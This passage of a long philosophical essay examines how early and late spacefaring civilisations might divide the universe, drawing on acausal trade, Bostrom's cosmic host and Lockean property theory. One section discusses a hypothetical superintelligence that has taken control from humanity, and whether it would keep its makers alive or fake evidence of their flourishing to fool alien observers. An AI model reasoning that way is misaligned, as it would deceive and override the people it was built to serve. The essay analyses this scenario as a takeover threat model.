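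6. When two of them meet, the stronger one keeps its commitment.

Step 4 requires a civilisation to predict beings it has never observed, and step 6 requires it to give something up after learning that it is the stronger side.

The rule could include any of three promises:

- **Share with those you meet.** The stronger power promotes the weaker one's goals as well as its own. In a "values handshake", both adopt a blend of their two sets of goals.
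- **Leave them their own territory.** The weaker power keeps its star system and does what it likes there.
- **Spare young civilisations that have built nothing yet.** The stronger power stays away from their planets, sends no signals and hides its large engineering works, much as in the zoo hypothesis.

A power can lose far more by sharing everything than by leaving others their territory. If it splits everything equally among itself and all the newcomers it has met, it has half left after one meeting and 1 per cent after 99, unless the newcomers bring resources of their own. If it only leaves each newcomer one star, it gives up 99 of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars after 99 meetings. That promise is much easier to keep, but if we are the newcomers, it might leave us nothing beyond the Solar System.

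### Sharing as insurance

Suppose two civilisations at a similar stage of development live a thousand light years apart. When one builds a superintelligence, it cannot tell whether the other has done so in the past thousand years, because light from that period has not reached it. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being stronger, and the whole region is worth 1 to whoever gets it.

If each side's utility is the square root of its share, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth 0.5, while a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Sharing works like insurance, because each side gives up part of a possible win to avoid losing everything. If utility is instead proportional to share, both options are worth 0.5, so the only reason to share is to avoid losses from conflict.

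| Goals and cost of conquest | Winner takes all | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, nothing destroyed | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Square root, 30% of the region destroyed | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Linear, nothing destroyed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear, 30% destroyed | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Insurance is also worth less to a power that is confident of winning. A commenter on *The Demiurge's Older Brother* points out that a machine built early in the universe's history has good reason to think it is among the oldest, and so would want better terms.

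Suppose a power with square-root utility has a probability p of being the stronger side, and can choose the fraction y that every winner must give the loser. Its expected utility is p√(1 − y) + (1 − p)√y, which is greatest when

y = (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

| Its chance of being stronger | Share it would want winners to give losers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

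A power that arose when few others could have existed would therefore choose a rule that gives latecomers very little. But even 0.01 per cent of the Milky Way is 25 million stars, far more than the one star the territory promise might leave us.

### Would the stronger side keep its promise?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take the traveller to town only in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but the driver would have left behind anyone who reasoned that way.

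An early power that has met a weaker latecomer is like the traveller in town. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects from now on. Keeping the promise cannot change the past and means giving up territory, so a causal reasoner would break it unless doing so had bad consequences later.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which side it was on. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss. A perfect predictor asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. It would also share after learning that it was the stronger civilisation,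 if a promise to share had looked worthwhile beforehand.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would take both boxes and about 20 per cent would take only the first. Decision theorists were especially likely to take both.

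*On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when the boxes are transparent. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, but whatever you see in the boxes, taking both gets you $1,000 more. By the same reasoning, powers that keep their promises might do better on average, but a power that has already won would still do better by breaking its promise.

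A causal reasoner could commit to a bargain before it knew whether it would win. Oesterheld explains that it would have reason to do so only to influence predictions that others make afterwards, because its commitment cannot affect earlier ones. In a comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, Luke Perrin suggests that a machine unable to make commitments could build a successor that can, and hand over control. But a power that first thinks about latecomers after conquering a galaxy has little reason to do either.

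The decision theory that early powers use matters more to a latecomer than which theory is correct. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that agents who reason acausally will not necessarily acquire more resources than others. We therefore cannot assume that the powers that spread farthest would keep an acausal promise.

### Helping without being repaid

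Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that agents too far apart to ever interact can still benefit one another, because similar agents tend to make similar decisions. Choosing to help others is evidence that agents elsewhere who reason like you are doing the same.

Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Each of 20 people who think alike can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Whatever the others do, taking the $5 leaves you $5 better off. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. If your choice is strong evidence about what the others will choose, you should expect to do better by giving.

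In a very large universe, even a weak correlation could matter. If your cooperation makes each of a billion other agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more of them to do so.

In an ordinary exchange, two parties help each other, and each can stop if the other cheats. In evidential cooperation, the agents you help don't have to be the ones who help you, and nobody can check what you do. You would gain nothing by pretending to help, because that would be evidence that others were pretending too.

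This could give a strong power a reason to help a latecomer that can never repay it. In another of Oesterheld's examples, people stand on a ladder, and each can give $5 to the person below or keep $2. If nobody knows their position, you should expect the person above you to choose as you do. You then expect $5 if you give and $2 if you don't.

If everyone knows their position, the person at the top keeps the $2 because nobody is above them. The person below foresees this and does the same, and so does everyone further down. Updateless players avoid this because they choose as if they did not know their position.

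Oesterheld also imagines a civilisation whose advisers recommend destroying a more primitive one for its resources. He thinks the civilisation should refuse if its decisions correlate closely enough with those of other civilisations. He suggests that civilisations might hide their strength so that nobody knows which is strongest, since the strongest would have less reason to be kind if it knew.

How strong must the correlation be? Suppose sparing a newcomer costs a power c, and being spared by a stronger power is worth b. If its decision to spare raises the probability that the stronger power does the same by δ, it should spare the newcomer when

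δb > c.

If the other side makes the same choice 80 per cent of the time, δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a civilisation must gain at least 1.67 times as much from being spared as it gives up by sparing the other. If δ is 0.01, it must gain at least 100 times as much as it gives up.

Suppose a power with linear goals controls the whole Milky Way and sees a 1 per cent chance that a stronger power will arrive. If the rule lets the weaker side keep everything it holds, giving up one star is worthwhile as long as δ is above one in 2.5 billion. If the rule guarantees the weaker side only one star, giving one up is never worthwhile, because the power loses a star for certain in return for a small chance of keeping one. A power with linear goals therefore has no reason to make the promise that is easiest to keep.

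Cooperation on the largest scale also requires a power to care about places it will never see, and to know enough about distant agents' goals to promote them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which agents must settle on a compromise while uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. Even a power that cooperated in this way might not spare us, because it would try to benefit many distant value systems, and our planet could be more useful to them if it were turned into something else.

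### Promises to beings that may never exist

The promise to spare young civilisations matters most to us and is the hardest to justify. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the simulated older machine demands that others leave its creators alone in any world where it does not exist yet, and threatens to destroy any machine that has not committed to this. The younger machine objects that the older one has no leverage before it exists and no reason to carry out the threat afterwards.

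Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, similarly objects that an agent that already exists gains nothing from a deal with one that never will. Its simulated predecessor might have gained by agreeing to such a deal, but once the agent exists, "never-existence insurance always arrives too late". An early power does not need to make a deal to protect its creators, because they have already built it.

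Armstrong allows that the deal could still be worthwhile if a large network of agents enforced it, or if an agent cared about other worlds in which it had never existed. But enforcement is dangerous, because a power that has taken thousands of inhabited planets may be stronger than one that left them alone. An enforcer would have to risk its survival for civilisations that might later compete with it.

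One commenter on Alexander's story expects something closer to a cartel, in which existing machines would make peace with one another and conquer every species that had not yet built a machine, to prevent new competition. This arrangement would satisfy the promises about sharing and territory but be disastrous for us.

Another commenter questions why sparing a species should mean leaving it untouched. If aliens changed a species' religion, it would later build a different machine from the one it would have built if left alone, and either machine would owe its existence to the aliens' choice. The aliens therefore cannot use the interests of possible future machines to decide which one to bring about. The case for leaving a species alone is stronger if it rests on the interests of its existing members.

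### Can one power model another well enough?

Alexander's machine simulates the older machine to learn what it would accept. But it builds the simulation from its own assumptions, so it may learn only what it would itself accept. Both sides also need to reach compatible rules, and neither can correct the other's mistakes before they meet.

According to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, there are more possible trading partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to consider. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* instead approaches such cooperation through "psychohistory", Isaac Asimov's fictional science of predicting whole societies. Knowing how common different types of civilisation are would be much easier than knowing each one.

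Statistics would be least useful for dealing with unusual civilisations, and we do not know whether humanity is typical. In another post in his series, also called *Acausal trade* (2017), Armstrong concludes that there may be no acausal trade if every agent is unusual enough and their goals differ enough.

A civilisation also has to distinguish promises from bluffs. Some commenters on *The Demiurge's Older Brother* imagine machines reading each other's source code. Others reply that a neural network might have no readable code that proves anything. A stronger machine might show a false version of itself.

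When two powers meet, the weaker one has more trouble checking whether the other would keep the bargain. The stronger one can study the latecomer closely and judge whether it would have shared if their positions had been reversed. The latecomer can do little to check the stronger one, and would be powerless against it even if it discovered a lie.

### Rival rules and powers that eliminate newcomers

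Powers could make commitments that conflict. Suppose two equally strong powers want a region worth 100 points, and a war would leave each with an expected 35. If neither has made a commitment, they split the region equally. If only one has committed to demanding 60, the other accepts 40 to avoid a war. If both have committed to demanding 60, they fight because the region can't satisfy both demands.

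In this example, a power is better off making the demand if the chance that the other side has also committed to it is below two thirds. If each power commits with probability two thirds, neither can do better by changing its policy, and they go to war in 44 per cent of meetings. Intelligence alone would not prevent this. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains, a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knows at the time and still lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

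A civilisation can also use commitments to blackmail others. One commenter on Alexander's story jokingly warns aliens that he will try to build a weapon to destroy any civilisation that doesn't promise to be nice to humans and send chocolate. A power that gave in to such threats would encourage more of them. If it ignored all threats, it would also ignore the one meant to protect young civilisations in the story.

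Some powers might instead commit to killing every younger machine and every species that might build one, as another commenter proposes. A reply points out that this could end badly for the killer if it later met a stronger power. But a power almost certain that it was the strongest would have little to fear, and it would also be the most dangerous to latecomers.

A promise that most powers keep would not protect everyone, because a single power may decide what happens across a whole region. If nine out of ten powers spared young civilisations, those in the territory of the tenth would still be destroyed.

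### Why a superintelligence might keep its makers alive

A recent argument applies the same reasoning to Earth. Suppose we build a superintelligence that takes control and does not care about us. It might still keep us alive because it expects to meet other civilisations, which could judge it by how it treated its makers. Even if the first meeting were hundreds of millions of years away, a patient machine might already care about its reputation.

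The strength of this reason depends on how the machine makes decisions:

| Type of reasoning | When the machine would spare us |
|---|---|
| Causal | If sparing us would lead others to treat it better, or if we were useful in some other way |
| Evidential | If sparing us was good evidence that it would survive and do well, though ruthlessness might be better evidence |
| Updateless | If a general policy of sparing makers would benefit machines that reason as it does |

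Keeping us alive would also preserve the machine's options, since killing us would be irreversible, and it would use very little of the machine's resources. About 10²² stars are within reach, so a machine with linear goals should give up the Sun if doing so would increase its expected share by more than one part in 10²².

One reply is that a superintelligence could become so sure sparing us would bring no benefit that even this small sacrifice would not be worthwhile. A probability of one in 10²² is about the chance of 73 fair coins all landing heads. That level of confidence seems possible for a narrow factual question, but harder to justify for a claim about every civilisation the machine might meet.

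A stronger objection is that the machine might be able to impress others using fewer resources than keeping us alive would take. It could fake evidence that we were flourishing, or scan our brains and store the data in case an alien civilisation wanted to buy it. If observers could inspect the machine's mind directly, they might not need to see living humans. If keeping us alive took almost no resources, doing so would not be convincing evidence of generosity.

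The machine might also kill us to stop us from building a rival or helping one. Even if it spared us, it might keep us in poor conditions with no control over our future. Because it expects to meet other civilisations, it has some reason not to kill us, but much less reason to give us a good life or a large share of space.

### What could humans promise now?

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space. The message would ask other civilisations to treat any AI from Earth more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and promise that we would do the same for AIs from elsewhere. The text could also become part of an AI's training data and influence how it treats us, even if no alien received the message.

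The promise would be hard to believe. It is meant to protect us if an AI takes control, but in that case we would probably be unable to keep it. If we stayed in control, the promise would not bind later generations, who might have to keep it millions of years from now. Other civilisations could not verify our intentions from a radio signal. After a thousand years, the message would also have reached only those within a thousand light years.

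We also have little to offer in return. We can promise to spare weaker civilisations, but we have never had power over one. A stronger civilisation could examine how we treat animals and weaker groups of people, but it would have to guess whether we would treat aliens the same way.

We may have more influence through the AI systems we build. Oesterheld recommends ensuring that future superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory, so that they can cooperate with distant agents whose values we cannot yet work out. Bostrom argues that we may have prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that follows the norms of a cosmic host, his name for any entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. But we do not yet know how to give an AI a commitment it would keep for millions of years, or how to prove to anyone else that we had done so.

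## Does arriving first give a right to rule?

An early power does not gain a right to rule just because latecomers may have to obey it. Bostrom argues that newcomers would have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect an order that older powers had established, which might favour whoever came first. Yet most theories of how people come to own unclaimed things limit what a first arrival may take.

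### The cosmic host

Bostrom's argument about the cosmic host, the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, has four steps:

1. Such entities probably exist somewhere.
2. They may share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions.
3. Newcomers have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. If we build a superintelligence, we should therefore make it a good citizen of that order.

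The first step does not require an early power near us. The host could consist of civilisations far away in an infinite universe, beings in other universes, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. It could even include a superintelligence that we build. Bostrom doubts that the observable universe contains another civilisation, but his argument does not depend on whether it does.

Shared norms could arise in two ways. Advanced civilisations might come to want the same things, perhaps because they all rely on AI advisers and can redesign themselves. If their aims stayed different, they could still agree on rules by meeting or by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies may want the same rule. Two countries at war, for example, may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might instead ignore or fight one another.

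The prudential reason to respect the norms is that the host may be able to affect things we care about. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms. If it doesn't, we might still owe them respect, as guests follow house rules and immigrants obey laws they had no part in making. The host's members also probably know far more than we do, so they may be better judges of right and wrong.

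### Influence without control

If the host cannot reach a place, it could still influence it by acting on things that people there care about. Suppose we want people in distant galaxies to live well, and the host controls those galaxies. It could treat those people better if it predicts that we will respect its norms here. If we foresee this, we have a reason to cooperate, as in other acausal bargains.

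We might also come under the host's direct control later, by meeting one of its members or by building a superintelligence that joins it. A host that could already control us might choose not to. Bostrom compares such a host to parents who want their child to take over the family farm. They could guarantee this with a serum, but refuse because they respect the child's freedom.

A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms and much better at putting them into effect. Bostrom therefore thinks the host may want us to build one, and may dislike delays that make it more likely that we never will. He thinks a leading developer's six-month pause for safety checks is less risky than a six-month worldwide ban, which might become permanent. But this reasoning would make a political decision about AI depend on the supposed wishes of beings nobody has observed.

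### What a newcomer might get

A good citizen would not have to give up everything. Bostrom suggests that the norms might let it use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes and give it some say over the norms themselves. He lists several possible ways to share out that say:

- one vote per person, per country or per civilisation
- one vote per joule of usable energy or per basic computer operation
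- more votes for earlier civilisations
- more votes for more powerful civilisations
- more votes for civilisations with certain kinds of preferences

A latecomer's influence could depend heavily on how votes are allocated. Suppose an early power is 900 million years old and holds 999 galaxies, while a latecomer is 100 million years old and holds one. The latecomer gets half the votes if each civilisation has one vote, 10 per cent if votes are proportional to age, and 0.1 per cent if they are proportional to energy.

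Allocating votes by energy would reward civilisations for seizing territory, and allocating votes by population would reward them for multiplying. Allocating votes by age would not encourage a race, because no civilisation can speed up its ageing. Under this system, the early power's advantage would shrink over time. After another 10 billion years, the latecomer in the example would have 48 per cent of the votes.

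Bostrom says we should not disregard the existing order and insist on the scheme we think fairest. This makes the first arrivals' advantage hard to challenge. Somebody has to decide how to weight the votes before anyone can vote, and the earliest civilisations may have decided this long before the others existed.

### Norms, domination and alien minds

The argument needs five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

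1. Advanced civilisations are rational in a sense we would recognise.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over huge distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Some of those preferences give us reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance could matter if the stakes were high enough, but only if we had some idea of what the norms required.

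The fourth assumption raises the question of whether the host's rules would be norms. A norm is a standard that several parties expect one another to follow, and it lasts because they enforce it on each other or because each holds back as long as the others do. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is a form of domination. A single early power that confines latecomers to their home stars dominates them, even if it calls the arrangement a law. The latecomers would have a self-interested reason to obey, but most of the moral reasons would disappear.

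In one of Bostrom's own examples, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Here the strong party gives way to the others, which is the opposite of what happens when an early power imposes its rules on latecomers.

The host may also be only a small part of all advanced civilisations. If most civilisations took no part in its agreements, it is hard to see why those agreements should bind them. Civilisations that slept while others made the rules might reject those rules when they wake.

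Shared norms also seem less likely if alien minds differ greatly from ours. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent but don't build radio telescopes or seem to need them. An alien species could be skilled at achieving its goals and have no concept of fairness. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports that some writers on the ethics of space think our ideas of justice can apply to extraterrestrials and even to AI. Even if those ideas tell us how to treat aliens, they don't show that aliens would reason in the same way.

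Even AIs from one planet may disagree. In an early test, three models from 2025 responded to 30 moral dilemmas after reading principles that gave varying weight to cosmic norms. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans, and Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer towards the host's supposed wishes. These models are far from superintelligent, and many of the dilemmas came from fiction, so the test is only weak evidence about what older minds would conclude.

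A few norms might suit almost any cooperative civilisation. They could include keeping beliefs accurate, giving some weight to everyone who can suffer, seeking compromise and avoiding irreversible steps. The norm against irreversible steps would give an early power a reason not to lock in its own plan for a whole region.

### Could we bargain with a superintelligence we build?

If the host wants a superintelligence here that follows its norms, it needs us to build one, which might give us some leverage. We would agree to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, and in return it would protect our interests and leave us a tiny part of space.

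Our bargaining position is weak because we may build a superintelligence anyway. Anyone who could predict us well enough to make the deal would foresee this and would have no need to offer us anything in return. Once built, the machine would already have what it wanted from us. It would have a reason to keep the deal only if it cared about norms across the universe and thought its treatment of us was evidence about how similar machines behave elsewhere. As it learned more, it might stop believing this. We could seek promises from less capable AIs along the way, but those promises might not bind their successors.

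### What Locke's condition allows

An early power that cannot justify its position by appealing to shared norms might say that it got there first. In *Of Property* (1689), Locke argued that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Nobody loses when someone drinks from a river, because the whole river remains. Locke thought the same was true of land in the first ages of the world.

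Locke assumed a natural limit on property: nobody could work all the land or consume more than a small part of what it produced, so each person's neighbours would still have room for a holding as good and as large. Self-replicating probes remove that limit, because a civilisation that builds one can eventually work every galaxy it can reach.

Locke also held that people may not take more than they can use before it spoils. If someone fences a field and lets the crop rot, anyone else may take the field. A quiet power that never intends to use most of its stars would therefore have a poor claim to them. A sleeping power that is saving its matter for a colder universe has a better claim, because it loses very little of that matter while it waits.

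Locke thought that enclosing land could even help others. If ten cultivated acres produce as much as a hundred wild ones, the farmer who encloses ten "may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind". This defence works for an early power only if it leaves some galaxies to latecomers or shares what it makes from those it takes, because otherwise its efficiency benefits no one else.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes an argument which implies that if a finite stock ever runs out, nobody can have gained permanent ownership of any of it. Suppose a region has three galaxies, and each civilisation that arrives takes one. The fourth finds nothing left, so the third broke Locke's condition, that enough and as good be left for others, when it took the last galaxy. But if the third had no right to take that galaxy, the second had left it with none it could rightfully take,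 and so wronged it. By the same reasoning, the first wronged the second.

### Nozick's weaker condition

Nozick avoids this conclusion by separating two ways that taking something can make others worse off. They may lose the chance to own it, or the freedom to use it as they did before. His weaker condition rules out only uncompensated losses of the second kind. Under that condition, the argument about the three galaxies fails, because a civilisation that can't own a galaxy may still be free to use one.

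Under this condition, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it. An early power would likewise have to let latecomers use a star they needed to survive.

Whether the early power owes more than this depends on what we compare the latecomer's situation with. In Olson's case of two civilisations whose ships fly at half the speed of light, the latecomer gets about 770 million galaxies, compared with 2.2 billion if it had been alone. It has lost nothing compared with what it was using before it met the early power, but it has lost the use of 1.4 billion galaxies compared with a universe in which the early power never existed. Nozick says that choosing the right comparison needs more work than he gives it. He expects owners to break his condition only in something like a catastrophe,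 because private ownership makes a society so much more productive. An early power could therefore keep almost everything if it gave latecomers enough useful technology.

Another of Nozick's examples is better for latecomers. Someone finds a medicine in a remote place and takes the whole supply. At first this harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so the finder's rights might weaken. Nozick supports time limits on patents for the same reason. If an early power reached a galaxy a hundred million years before we could have, this reasoning would give it sole control for only about that long, until we could use the galaxy ourselves.

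It is also unclear how much the first to arrive can claim. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He thinks someone who builds a fence would presumably own only the fence and the ground directly under it. By that standard, a 30-gram garrison orbiting a star gives its owner a claim to almost nothing.

### Claims of civilisations that do not exist yet

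Most latecomers do not yet exist when an early power takes their region. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Locke and Limits on Land Ownership*, argues that Locke's condition, that enough and as good be left for others, holds for all time. Dennis (2014) reads the condition as presumably covering all future generations. Under that reading, if new civilisations could keep arising without limit, no early power could rightfully take even one galaxy permanently.

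Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, calls a "first come first served" policy absurd because it leaves future generations nothing to take. He imagines representatives who must agree on a rule without knowing which generation they speak for, a method borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. They would give everyone a fair share of the benefits of natural resources, since any of them might represent the last to arrive. If representatives of different civilisations didn't know the order in which their civilisations would arrive, they would have the same reason to protect latecomers.

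Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, analyse a case very close to ours, in which later people arise through natural forces and never meet the earlier ones. They first ask whether such people can have rights. If rights protect a person's choices, someone who does not exist yet may have none. But if you set a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow, you seem to violate that person's rights, even though they had none when you acted. An early power does much the same if it leaves machines behind to destroy any species that builds a rocket.

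If future people have rights, Steiner and Vallentyne think each should get an equally valuable opportunity to use natural resources. If resources are worth 90 units and ten people exist, each may take 9 units, as long as they don't use them up. When 20 more people arrive, a fair share falls to 3 units, and the first ten must each hand over the other 6 or pay for them.

The rule could apply to civilisations if we count each as one person. Suppose an early power reaches a million galaxies, and nine latecomers arise there afterwards:

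| Rule | What the early power may keep | What each latecomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Everything | Nothing |
| Nozick's weaker condition | Nearly everything, if it makes up for any loss of use | Enough to be no worse off than if nobody owned the galaxies |
| A decent share for all | Nearly everything | Enough for an adequate life |
| Equal shares | 100,000 galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |

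Steiner and Vallentyne think leaving others a decent share is too little, because one person could ruin most of a rich world and still leave everyone else an adequate life. They also count individuals instead of groups, but an early power could not enlarge its claim by having more children, because they hold that people who deliberately have children must provide for them out of their own share.

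Cosmic expansion makes equal shares harder to define. Suppose one civilisation can reach 20 billion galaxies, and another arises nearby a billion years later, when only 16 billion are still within reach. If the first owes nothing for losses that nature causes, it can take the 4 billion that the second will never reach and half of the remaining 16 billion, which gives it 12 billion and leaves 8 billion for the second. The philosopher Axel Gosseries reads Locke's condition this way, though he recognises that the result is implausible. Steiner and Vallentyne think everyone has an equal claim to what nature provides, whenever they are born, so each civilisation should get 10 billion.

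Owning the space around a latecomer would not give an early power authority over the latecomer. Steiner and Vallentyne discuss an example from Eric Mack in which people surround a woman without touching her. The people around her claim no land, but she cannot leave without pushing through them. Mack concludes that there must be limits on how people use space, even when they don't claim to own it. Surrounding a latecomer's star with garrisons would be wrong for the same reason.

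### If humanity came first

Being first could also count against an early power, because a planet may already have had life when its ships arrived. *Against the Empire* (2008) calls it an act of aggression to take resources that another intelligent species controls, and warns that widespread colonisation would destroy local biospheres. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks when, if ever, it became wrong for aliens to colonise Earth. It could have become wrong around 4 billion years ago if all life has a claim to its planet, or much later if only beings that can feel or choose have one.

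We would face the same question about other planets. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) argues that even if Mars is lifeless now, we must consider how our presence could affect life there over geological timescales. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) discusses preserving planets in proportion to how unusual they are.

We might not have to give up much to leave room for new life. If we left one in every thousand of the Milky Way's stars untouched, chosen for their planets, we would preserve about 250 million systems. But this would leave each new civilisation little more than its home system. To give latecomers equal shares, we would have to reserve whole galaxies and hand them over when they were needed. Our descendants would have to honour this arrangement for hundreds of millions of years, although they could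 gain a great deal by taking the galaxies for themselves.

Human law offers only a weak precedent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from owning the Moon. The Prindle Institute (2023) discusses a proposal, based on Locke, to let nations and companies claim parts of it by working there, and raises the concern that this would set off a race to be first. Neither approach sets anything aside for civilisations that might arise later.

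An early power could avoid all these duties by preventing any latecomers from existing. Luper-Foy accepts that we could escape our obligations to future generations by having no children, and Steiner and Vallentyne agree that nobody has a right to come into existence. On these views, a power that sterilised every planet before intelligent life evolved would wrong no future civilisation. To condemn it, we would have to say that the loss of those civilisations is bad in itself, or that the microbes and animals on those planets matter.

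We could also create latecomers, rather than prevent them, by sending microbes to lifeless planets. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, weighs the enormous happiness this might eventually bring against suffering on an astronomical scale. We could also owe the resulting civilisations a great deal. In one of Steiner and Vallentyne's examples, two people have 30 units of resources each, and one deliberately creates a third person. The newcomer is entitled to 30 units, all of which must come from the creator's share. If we were similarly responsible for a civilisation that grew from our microbes, we could have to give up our entire share after seeding a single planet. But the example assumes that the creator knows exactly who will exist, and nobody could predict what microbes would become after billions of years.

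## How much would be lost if others held most of the future?

Whether an unfair division of space would be a great loss depends on what people want from the future. If others took 95 per cent of the reachable universe, as one earlier estimate suggests, we would still have about 60 billion stars for each person now alive. Even if we kept only the Sun, each person's share of its light would be more than 2,000 times the power the whole world uses today. People who want good lives for themselves and their families would hardly miss the other galaxies, but those who want humanity to have as many descendants as possible would lose almost everything they hoped for.

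The loss to humanity can differ greatly from the loss of value overall. Suppose an early power killed everyone on Earth, then filled the galaxies with lives as good as any our descendants would have led. Humanity would have lost everything, but the universe would contain about as much good as if we had settled it ourselves. If the power instead left us in peace but filled the galaxies with misery, humanity would lose little, but the universe would be far worse.

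### A small calculation

Let s be our share of a region. Let r be the value others get from resources, divided by the value we would get from the same resources. If r is 0.5, others use the resources half as well as we would. If r is 0, they achieve nothing worthwhile, and if it is negative, they do more harm than good.

We can set the value of having the whole region ourselves at 1. If value is proportional to resources, the region's total value is

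s + r(1 − s).

If the value of each civilisation's holdings grows with the square root of their size, the total is

√s + r√(1 − s).

With 5 per cent of the region in our hands, the totals are:

| Others' use compared with ours (r) | Value proportional to resources | Value grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | −0.43 | −0.26 |

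If value is proportional to resources and others use them as well as we would, it doesn't matter who holds the region. Under the square-root rule, two equally good civilisations achieve more than one, because each does the most good with its first galaxies. This makes sense if a civilisation eventually runs out of new things to do and another would have different ideas. The square-root rule also reduces the loss when others waste what they take, from 95 to 78 per cent.

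### The case that civilisations are alike

The researcher Maxime Riché argues that r is probably close to 1. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) sets out two hypotheses. The first is that if we never expanded, others would eventually take most of the resources we would have used. The second is that spacefaring civilisations produce similar value from the same resources, whatever their origin. Riché calls the combination of the two existence neutrality. If both are true, whether we ever leave Earth matters little, and what we do if we leave matters much more.

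Riché expects similar value mainly because we know so little. We know of one civilisation at our stage and none that has spread through space, so Riché starts by treating ours as typical. Weak evidence that we are unusual changes little, because nobody knows how a species' character affects what its descendants do a billion years later. If human compassion raised the chance of a good future from 50 to 55 per cent, and a good future was worth the same whoever built it, r would still be 0.91.

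Riché also argues that civilisations become more alike on the way to the stars. Only a few individuals may shape how a civilisation expands. On Earth, this might be the ten most influential people in AI, or 10,000 if power is more spread out. They emerge from a series of races that each have few winners:

- Life based on carbon and water probably arises earliest and most often, because its ingredients are common.
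- Planets that stay habitable for billions of years produce most of the intelligent species.
- One species comes to dominate each of these planets.
- Regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes gain power over others, as do states that reward science and commerce.
- Companies that can afford the most computing power build the first superintelligent machines, and a few people decide what those machines do.

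Similar pressures may also produce similar values. On many planets, evolution should make eating feel good and injury feel bad. Family ties, repeated dealings and the need for a good reputation all favour cooperation, and species that cooperate badly may destroy themselves before they leave their home planet. Riché guesses that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value as we would from the same resources.

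Most of these races reward speed and competence. A species could win them all while caring nothing for anyone outside its own group. So the argument gives us more reason to expect that others will match our abilities than that they will use galaxies as well as we would.

### Reasons to expect a difference

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes earlier writers who disagree about how humans compare with aliens. Brian Tomasik thinks that we may be more compassionate than a random spacefaring species, but that a human-built future might also contain more of what we would recognise as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni weighs our growing concern for strangers and animals against factory farming, genocide and an unusual readiness for planned aggression.

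Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would want after careful reflection probably depends on our brains and culture. If so, our descendants would be more likely than aliens to create a future we would approve of. This is a good reason to expect r to be below 1 if we judge the future by human preferences, but not if we give the preferences of every species equal weight.

Other civilisations might not be conscious. One set of guesses puts the odds at two or three to one against consciousness being common among advanced species. If only conscious experience has value, and a civilisation has a one in three chance of being conscious, r would be about 0.33, even if conscious aliens did as well as we would.

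MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of a future as a product of several factors, so one serious failure can ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose there are ten factors, and we would score 90 per cent on each while others would score 80 per cent. Our future would then reach 35 per cent of the maximum value and theirs 11 per cent, which makes r about 0.3. Small differences between civilisations could therefore matter a great deal. But if we have no idea which side would score higher, Riché can still say that the two futures have similar expected value.

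### The 2025 debate

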